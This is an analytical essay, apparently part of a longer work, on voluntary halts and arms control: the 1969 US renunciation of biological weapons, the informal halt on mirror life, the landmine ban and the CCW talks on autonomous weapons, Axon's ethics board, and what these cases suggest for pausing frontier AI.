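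Some of the pressure came from outside government. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued for years that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from germ weapons, and that by perfecting them it would show poorer countries how to kill on the same scale cheaply. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which circulated privately that September. Another paper, on toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, followed in January 1970. A month later Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins. Meselson had gained some influence by advising officials, with little complicity because he had not helped to build the weapons.

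Nixon gave up the weapons that the armed forces valued least. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put the decision into effect, let existing chemical stockpiles stay overseas and exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American troops were using in Vietnam. The White House hoped that the announcement would persuade the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, but senators disputed those exemptions and did not approve it until the end of 1974.

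The decision had a quicker effect abroad. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. Soviet negotiators dropped this demand in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The American renunciation was not the only reason for the treaty, but it made negotiation easier because one of the two superpowers had already accepted the main requirement.

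The convention provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it almost at once. Around 1973 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the wider weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists used recombinant DNA to make germs that resist antibiotics. This work was close to the first type of experiment that Berg's group had asked colleagues to postpone, and it was meant for biological weapons, which had been left off the agenda at Asilomar. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Two biologists who campaign against mirror life recall in Think Global Health that South Africa also pursued biological weapons in secret in the 1980s.

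The Soviet programme dated back to the 1920s, so the American decision did not cause it, but the decision also failed to end it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped. If so, the renunciation could not have reassured them, because they had no way to check it. Anyone who hopes rivals will follow a unilateral pause has to explain how those rivals will know it is real.

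Yet Nixon's decision did not depend on the Soviet response. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little when the Soviet Union cheated. The convention also made germ weapons so illegitimate that even the Soviet Union hid its own, and no government today openly claims to have any. Stopping first was therefore worthwhile, though it left the world exposed to the Soviet germ weapons programme, the largest ever built.

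### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Its molecules would work together normally, but immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape. Mirror bacteria might therefore evade all three, cause fatal infections in many species and spread as an invasive species. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) calls catastrophic harm to people, animals and plants plausible.

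Scientists first raised the danger in 1992, also in Science, but funders kept supporting work toward mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation made two awards totaling nearly $4 million for research that aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes related projects funded with Chinese and European public money. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, so mirror bacteria might have been used to make new drugs. The idea also excited scientists. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that it was "inherently incredibly cool" and that a mirror cell would be a second tree of life.

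The research that changed these scientists' minds began when someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested looking into mirror life, as Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In 2019 the organisation began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study this and other biological risks.

In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in Science, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not pose extraordinary dangers. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for several of them, according to the JCVI, a genetics institute where some of the authors work.

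The group considered harm reduction and rejected it. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but according to Think Global Health, once the bacterium existed, someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove that safeguard. John Glass, one of the authors, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust its containment.

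The scientists working toward mirror life were harder to replace than George. The technical report predicted that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. But very few people were pursuing it, and no keener rival was waiting to take over, so when these scientists stopped, they removed much of the existing effort.

Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, does not accept the warning. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of sounding an alarm so early. Ireland reports that computer simulations support the fear about antibiotics, but that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady,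 a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test the immune question directly, which they could do without building anything dangerous.

The case for giving up mirror life holds even if the danger is uncertain, because little would be lost. The WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, and points out that chemists may be able to make enough mirror molecules for medicine without a living cell. Even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs those benefits. The same argument is harder to make for halting AI, which already has many valuable uses.

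By late 2026 the response to mirror life had gone further than the response to recombinant DNA in 1974, but it was still mostly voluntary. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work, ECOticias reports, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse. The US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop in 2026, but their workshops do not make recommendations.

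The strongest government action came in a policy on high-risk biology that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July. A footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among the research that federal agencies may not fund. According to another footnote, stopping all such research in the country, whoever pays for it, would take new legislation. No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article also describes the harm done by drawing lines too broadly. The American policy also covers research that makes germs more dangerous, and it prolongs the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

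Scientists agree much less about the steps that would lead to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's protein-building machinery, could make useful drugs in a test tube but would also bring mirror life closer. Fady would prefer that nobody built one but could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell. A rule for such cases is hard to find. At a 2026 debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for narrow, clear red lines over sweeping frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

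So far the halt has held. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and in November Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, confirmed that none existed. But the halt has been easy to keep, since most experts think the technology is 10 to 30 years away. James Smith, who directs a fund that organises discussions of the risk, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The halt will be harder to keep if the cost falls far enough for one determined laboratory to go ahead.

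In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), the policy researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues say the United States should promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so. They recommend approaching China first and working openly, because secrecy would breed the mistrust that leads to a race. Nixon's reasoning applies even more strongly to mirror bacteria, which would threaten the country that made them as much as its enemies, so a rival's programme is no reason to start one. Kalra and colleagues also call for monitoring and verification, which the 1972 convention lacked.

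### What made stopping possible

These cases suggest five conditions that help a halt to hold, and mirror life comes closest to meeting them all.

| Condition | In biology | For frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can do the work | Few laboratories in 1974; nobody yet for mirror life | Largely present: a small number of companies, all needing vast numbers of advanced chips |
| A few funders can withhold the money | Public agencies and foundations | Largely absent: many investors and paying customers |
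| Stopping costs little | A delay of months, weapons of doubtful use, or cells with few benefits | Absent for a general halt |
| Everyone knows what would end the halt | Stated in 1974 and, more loosely, for mirror life | Absent across the industry |
| Stopping pays even if a rival continues | True of germ weapons and probably of mirror life | Disputed |

People disagree most about the last condition. If a dangerous AI system would harm its owner as surely as everyone else, AI resembles mirror life, and the chance that a rival will build it gives a country no reason to build it too. But many people in the industry believe that the first developer to build very capable AI safely would gain a decisive advantage. They think a developer that stopped alone would hand that advantage to someone less careful. The biological cases can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI will do.

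Governments could make up for the lack of a shared funder by passing a law that forbids every company at once from doing what none will give up alone. Checking compliance may also be easier than it was with germ weapons, because training a frontier model takes large data centres that are hard to hide, while a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Inspectors would still need to find out what the chips were computing. Some companies have named conditions under which they would pause alone, but each company sets and interprets its own conditions, which don't bind the others.

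The difference in timing is harder to fix. Berg's group acted before anyone had built an industry on recombinant DNA, and the scientists who warned against mirror life acted at least a decade before anyone could make it. AI companies already have customers, shareholders and large staffs who would lose money if work halted. The companies would give up much less in a pause limited to particular kinds of AI research, with a fixed date for review and someone assigned to study the hazard. Such a pause would also be closer to what biologists accepted in 1974.

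## Ban or regulate: landmines and autonomous weapons

People who campaign against a weapon often have to choose between a full ban that the great powers refuse to join and weaker rules that those powers might accept. Opponents of landmines chose the ban in 1996 and had a treaty 14 months later. Opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have put most of their effort since 2014 into talks where the United States and Russia each hold a veto. In November 2026 those talks again ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty.

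The weaker rules are a legal form of harm reduction. A ban treaty commits its members to abstain, but does not legally bind anyone else.

### The mine protocol of 1996

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire, and it can do so decades after the war ends. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month.

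The existing rules belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. They did not cover civil wars, where much of the mine-laying took place. In May 1996 governments agreed on an amended mine protocol that covers civil wars and bans mines that metal detectors cannot find. Armies may still lay ordinary long-lasting mines, but only in areas that they mark, fence and monitor.

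Mines laid anywhere else, including those scattered from aircraft, must destroy themselves, at least 90% of them within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could leave up to 1,000 live after a month and up to 10 after four months. Governments could delay the most expensive changes for nine years.

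The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, judged this inadequate. Armies could go on using the mines they already had, and the rules were too complicated for conscripts and guerrillas to follow reliably. The protocol also approved self-destructing mines. Rich countries could afford to switch to them, but poorer armies were unlikely to give up mines that cost a few dollars while richer armies kept a more expensive kind. Unlike low-tar cigarettes, which are no safer for smokers, self-destructing mines are less dangerous to civilians, so the campaign's case rested mainly on the protocol legitimising mines and on how armies would behave in practice.

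The case for the protocol was that the great powers would accept it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined it and are still bound by it, but none of them has joined the ban. Because governments had already adopted the protocol, campaigners could pursue the ban without giving up the protocol, so they had little to lose by asking for more.

The choice was harder in 2011, when the United States proposed a CCW protocol that would have prohibited only cluster munitions made before 1980. A separate treaty, also negotiated outside the CCW, had already banned these weapons, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Campaigners and about 50 governments opposed the protocol because it would have approved newer cluster munitions, and it failed. Its defeat protected the stricter standard but left the great powers legally free to keep their oldest cluster munitions.

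### The Ottawa treaty

In October 1996 Canada invited governments that favoured a mine ban to a meeting in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote a draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997.

The organisers departed from the CCW's rules by requiring governments to endorse the aim of a total ban before they could take part fully, and by letting a two-thirds majority settle disputes. In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and permission to keep antipersonnel mines that it packed with anti-tank mines. Under the CCW's rules it could have blocked the treaty until it got these concessions, but the other governments in Oslo refused them, and the United States stayed out. That December 122 countries signed, and the campaign and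 its coordinator, Jody Williams, received the Nobel Peace Prize.

The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, which they can extend, to clear mined land. Membership reached 166 countries in 2025, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Clearance continues slowly. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), an announcement by the demining charity MAG.

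Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly report, recorded roughly 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the number then rose to at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020. These counts include victims of other unexploded ordnance and miss many people in countries at war. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that children make up 36% of the civilian casualties of known age since 1999. It attributes the latest increase mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. The increase therefore shows that the ban does little to protect people in countries outside it, but it is poor evidence that the ban fails among its members.

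### How the ban affected countries outside it

Supporters of bans often argue that a treaty changes behaviour even in countries that refuse to sign, because it makes the weapon shameful. The United States is their best example. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and has made none since 1997. Its forces have used hardly any since the 1991 Gulf War, and it has spent more than $5 billion on mine clearance and related work abroad.

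The treaty cannot explain all of this, since the export ban came five years earlier. American policy has also moved back and forth. Barack Obama restricted the use of antipersonnel mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's 2022 policy.

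Other countries outside the treaty changed less. Non-members still hold roughly 45 million antipersonnel mines, more than half of them in Russia. Russian forces have laid them across Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has never stopped using them. So the norm influenced some non-members, but mainly those that could fight without mines. Similarly, when Nixon renounced germ weapons, he gave up the weapons his armed forces valued least.

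### Five members leave

No country had left the treaty in its first 26 years. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawal, arguing that the threat from Russia had grown too serious to rule out any weapon. Finland announced in April that it also planned to withdraw. All five parliaments approved. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February, reducing the membership from 166 to 161.

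The Ottawa Treaty's withdrawal terms gave members that feared invasion a reason to leave while they were still at peace. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine did not withdraw before it was invaded, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

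Six European members of NATO border Russia, and Norway is the only one still in the landmine treaty. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines, at a time when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. This suggests that the ban lasted as long as its members did not expect to need mines, and that other bans accepted for the same reason could lose members when that changes.

Even so, the five countries had destroyed their stockpiles and now have to make or buy new mines. They also left openly, after public votes, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the germ weapons treaty and cheated. An open departure at least gives neighbours and campaigners time to respond. The greater danger is that other members will follow, now that five democracies have argued that the weapon is legitimate. The withdrawals did not cause the high casualties of 2025, because none took effect until the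 last days of that year.

### Three positions on autonomous weapons

A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it will kill. Several groups from the landmine campaign, including Human Rights Watch, helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. At first it wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. It now wants a treaty that would ban some of these weapons, including those that target people, and require meaningful human control over the rest.

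*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, and where, for how long and on what scale armies may use them. These rules are easier for armed forces to accept than a complete ban because a system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal. They are also harder to enforce. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets.

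Some governments prefer declarations of "responsible use", which are not legally binding. In February 2023 the United States proposed one under which armed forces should test their AI systems carefully, keep a responsible chain of command and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries endorsed it. In the same month the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on military AI, which the ICRC welcomed as a sign of "the appetite for political action".

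These declarations are the clearest case of harm reduction, because they invite the countries that build the weapons to build them more safely. The main argument for them is that the great powers will sign, but weakening the rules did not guarantee that those powers would stay. When the third summit in the series met in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

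### The talks in Geneva

CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of government experts two years later. The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any one country can block a decision. At the review conference of December 2021, after eight years of discussion, governments agreed only to hold ten more days of meetings the next year. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, said this fell "shockingly short". UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, compared the deadlock to the conditions that led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

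In 2023 CCW members told the experts to draft parts of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a text and kept revising it. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring team.

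Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries approved a version of the text, including a definition of the weapons, in early September 2026. American and Russian diplomats had first spent almost 15 hours revising it behind closed doors. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review AI-chosen targets before an attack. The revised text also dropped references to explaining how a system reached its decision, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post and on Human Rights Watch. The text still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

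Governments can vote on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its first resolution on them won 152 votes in 2023, and the next won 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. Support remained high in 2026, at 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia voted against the first three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third.

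Those majorities were less decisive than they look, because a country could vote yes without committing itself to anything. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to finish its text "with a view to future negotiation", but it did not start negotiations anywhere else or order another round of the informal consultations that 96 countries had attended that May. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls this "extremely disappointing" and urges governments to begin negotiating at once with whoever is willing.

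### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, had already described countries blocking observers and refusing to confirm the rules of procedure at earlier CCW meetings.

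Most countries supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the majority's proposal over the next few days.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
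| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 am. The experts will report in 2028, and what they produce may or may not be binding. Some negotiators told NPR that the result was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. The ICRC said it regretted the result.

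Russia was the most obstructive. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats say that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Israel and the United States also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and optional provisions. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had pressed for rules but softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

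### Talks without a treaty

Critics of the CCW say that its consensus rule lets governments appear active while they deploy autonomous weapons. The timeline is consistent with this criticism, since governments will have discussed the subject for 14 years by 2028 and armed forces have not waited for them to finish. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the American delegation asked for five more years of talks. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons are already in use, while NPR reports that humans are still in control, if very remotely. They disagree partly about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but both describe a technology that is spreading much faster than the talks are progressing.

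Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban, however. In 1995 the CCW prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before armies had begun to use them widely. Few armed forces depended on these lasers, so no country had a strong reason to veto the ban. The consensus requirement does the most damage when a powerful country values a weapon, which is also when restrictions would matter most.

The rule also suits governments that say they want a treaty. They can blame Russia for the lack of progress and avoid a decision that would annoy their allies or limit their own armed forces. They are free to negotiate elsewhere. The General Assembly arranged the talks that produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, although every nuclear-armed country stayed away. Løvold concludes that governments serious about autonomous weapons will now have to leave the CCW.

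The campaign has had some effect on what countries say. Even the United States and Russia accepted a text that calls human control necessary. The effort they spent on weakening a document with no legal force suggests that they expected its wording to matter later. But the campaign can't take all the credit, because the Pentagon already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a directive of 2012, before the campaign began. Trump ordered a revision of that directive in June 2026. There is little sign so far that the norm has slowed deployment by any major military power. (Anthropic's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons is a notable exception among companies.)

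A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably achieve less at first than the Ottawa treaty did. Britain, Japan and Turkey joined the mine ban, but the EU diplomats counted them among the opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons. The countries most eager for a treaty also have fewer autonomous weapons to give up, whereas the original members of the mine ban had millions of mines to destroy. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that criminals and other private groups can easily buy or build such weapons, and no treaty among governments would bind them.

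The willing countries would still lose little by starting negotiations elsewhere. They could keep attending the CCW until 2028, much as the 1996 protocol stayed in force alongside the mine ban. A treaty would also give Britain or Japan something definite to join later. If the willing countries wait, each new system will give another army a reason to oppose the rules.

The mine ban could do good without the great powers because each country that joined stopped laying mines and began clearing its own fields. The draft treaties on superintelligence that some campaigners now promote would need wider participation. If their drafters are right about the danger, a single country that stayed out could endanger everyone.

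## Advising a police technology company: Axon's ethics board

Axon is an Arizona company that makes Taser electric-shock weapons and is the main American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside advisers. The board persuaded Axon to keep face recognition off its cameras. In June 2022 nine of the twelve members resigned over a plan to station Taser-carrying drones in schools, and Axon paused the plan. By the end of 2025 the board no longer existed, and Axon was testing face recognition on police cameras in Canada.

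### Civil rights groups object

Axon (2018) announced the board on 26 April, the day of its first meeting. On the same day, 42 civil rights and civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, sent the members an open letter. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board*, the groups asked the board to declare some products unethical under any conditions, but did not ask anyone to step down. Their main concern was body cameras that recognise faces in real time, which they argued would discourage people from attending protests and sometimes mistake innocent people for suspects. An officer expecting a dangerous suspect might then use too much force. Harlan Yu, who ran Upturn, one of the groups that signed, wanted to draw "a bright ethical line", according to Stanford CIS's *Axon's police body cams could be getting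 an AI upgrade*.

The groups also objected to the board's membership, which included academics and former police chiefs but few people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. They wrote that the ethics process would have no legitimacy without people from those neighbourhoods.

Axon had invited people from the civil rights movement to join the board, but most declined. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) acknowledges that one reason was the non-disclosure agreement members had to sign. Members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not products it never released. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some gave the money away or refused it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, signed the letter while one of its staff, Jeremy Gillula, sat on the board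 in a personal capacity. Gillula told MuckRock, in *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*, that the board could advise Axon but not directly affect its policy.

### The face recognition advice

The board began with face recognition software that compares a face on camera with a database of known people. Members considered three fairly mild uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three raised problems. The software performed poorly on footage from body cameras, and it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop face-matching products. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, agreed not to sell them "at this time", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police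 trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

Axon gave up little by agreeing. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, and camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. Axon also faced pressure from outside the board. San Francisco had banned its own police from using face recognition a month earlier, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado, partly credited civil liberties campaigners for Axon's decision. Still, the campaigners did not take part in Axon's meetings, and the board obtained a public commitment from the company that dominated the market.

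The board had other successes, which its members later listed in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon withdrew a tool for collecting social media data and supported laws to control licence-plate readers. It also set up a panel of community leaders to comment on its products.

The civil rights groups had ruled out real-time face recognition for good, while the board left open whether it could ever be acceptable and promised to reconsider once the software was far more accurate and worked equally well for everyone. Both positions ruled out the technology in 2019, but under the board's, Axon might be able to adopt it later.

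### A vote against armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan for a Taser that police could fire from a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of deliberation that followed. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. A drone could bring a Taser within range without endangering an officer.

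The board considered only this use and designed a small trial with the best safeguards it could. A human would decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Elected lawmakers would have to approve the drones, police would publish video of each incident, and Axon could disable the drones of any force that misused them.

Even on those terms, the members voted eight to four against the trial in May 2022. The four in favour thought the chance to reduce police killings justified trying the drones in a few cities. The majority doubted the safeguards would survive wider sales. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, many of which enforce their own rules poorly, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. The evidence on existing Tasers was also mixed. One study found that Chicago police used force 10% more often after receiving Tasers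 and fired their guns no less often. Their use of force fell, however, once Axon changed its training materials.

Members also disagreed about whether Axon could start a race to the top. If it entered the market first with strong safeguards, lawmakers and the public might expect the same from its competitors. But its drones might encourage competitors to sell versions without safeguards, which would pressure Axon to weaken its own.

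### The resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. Remote operators would fly them from ceiling mounts, guided by networks of cameras. Axon planned a working prototype in 2023 and a complete system in 2024, according to Government Fleet. According to Police Magazine, Axon disclosed in the same announcement that most of its ethics board had advised against police drones.

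Smith argued that the only current response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that the public should debate an alternative. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he denied exploiting the shooting. But Axon had promised to consult the board before launching products that raised ethical concerns, and it told members about the school plan only shortly before announcing it. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, told The Markup in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), "I begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board.

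Nine members resigned on 6 June because Axon had ignored its promise to consult them and embraced the constant surveillance they had warned against for years. They wrote that they had always known Axon could reject their advice. They also thought the drones would not work, since mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone can't open a classroom door. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI, where some safety staff later faced a similar choice.

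Axon paused the project within days. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to the resignations, but the public reaction may have mattered as much. EFF had urged people to challenge Smith in an online Q&A about the drones. Smith then called the school drone "an idea, not a product", according to Police Magazine, so Axon lost no sales by pausing.

### What Axon did next

The board disbanded, and in September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found in 2023 that the council had published no reports on Axon's website and that the old board's reports were no longer there.

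By January 2023 Axon was promoting the drone idea again, according to The Record. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for police and soldiers. Axon told shareholders that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share its analysis when The Markup asked for it. It had not shipped any Taser drones by then. In October 2025 its president, Josh Isner, was still describing drones that would fly from school rooftops and shock an attacker, according to TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing* (2025).

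Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has moved faster than Axon. EFF reported that the company would test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. The drones can crash into an attacker or fire irritants. The resignations therefore delayed Axon's drones but did not keep armed drones out of schools.

Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it announced a trial with police in Edmonton, Alberta. About 50 officers wore cameras set to recognize some 7,000 people, most of whom the police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk. The officers received no alerts during the trial, and staff reviewed the matches later at the station. Smith (2025) argues in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the software has become much more accurate since 2019 and that police already use it in many places.

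Smith's point about accuracy appealed to a condition the old board had set. The software has probably improved greatly in six years, but Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had wanted the software to perform equally well for every group. Friedman said Axon should publish its test results.

The board had also said no community should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. McLeod said the police should have waited for her approval, but they said a trial did not need it, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The city's police commission had no objections. McLeod was still reviewing the project in April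 2026, when Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) identified the software supplier as Corsight AI, an Israeli company. That month Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

Axon could not easily argue that a competitor would have done the same. Motorola Solutions, its closest rival in body cameras, told the Associated Press that it could add face recognition but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. It did not rule out doing so later, and Axon's trial gives Motorola a commercial reason to reconsider.

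Smith also cited Axon's "reputation and practice of pausing when appropriate" as a reason to trust the company with face recognition. The board's advice against the technology had helped to earn Axon that reputation, so it now helps to legitimise the company's return to face recognition.

### City bans and company pauses

Campaigners who refused to work with suppliers of face recognition instead tried to stop their customers from using it. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using the technology. Boston, Portland and other cities followed with bans that also applied no matter which company supplied it.

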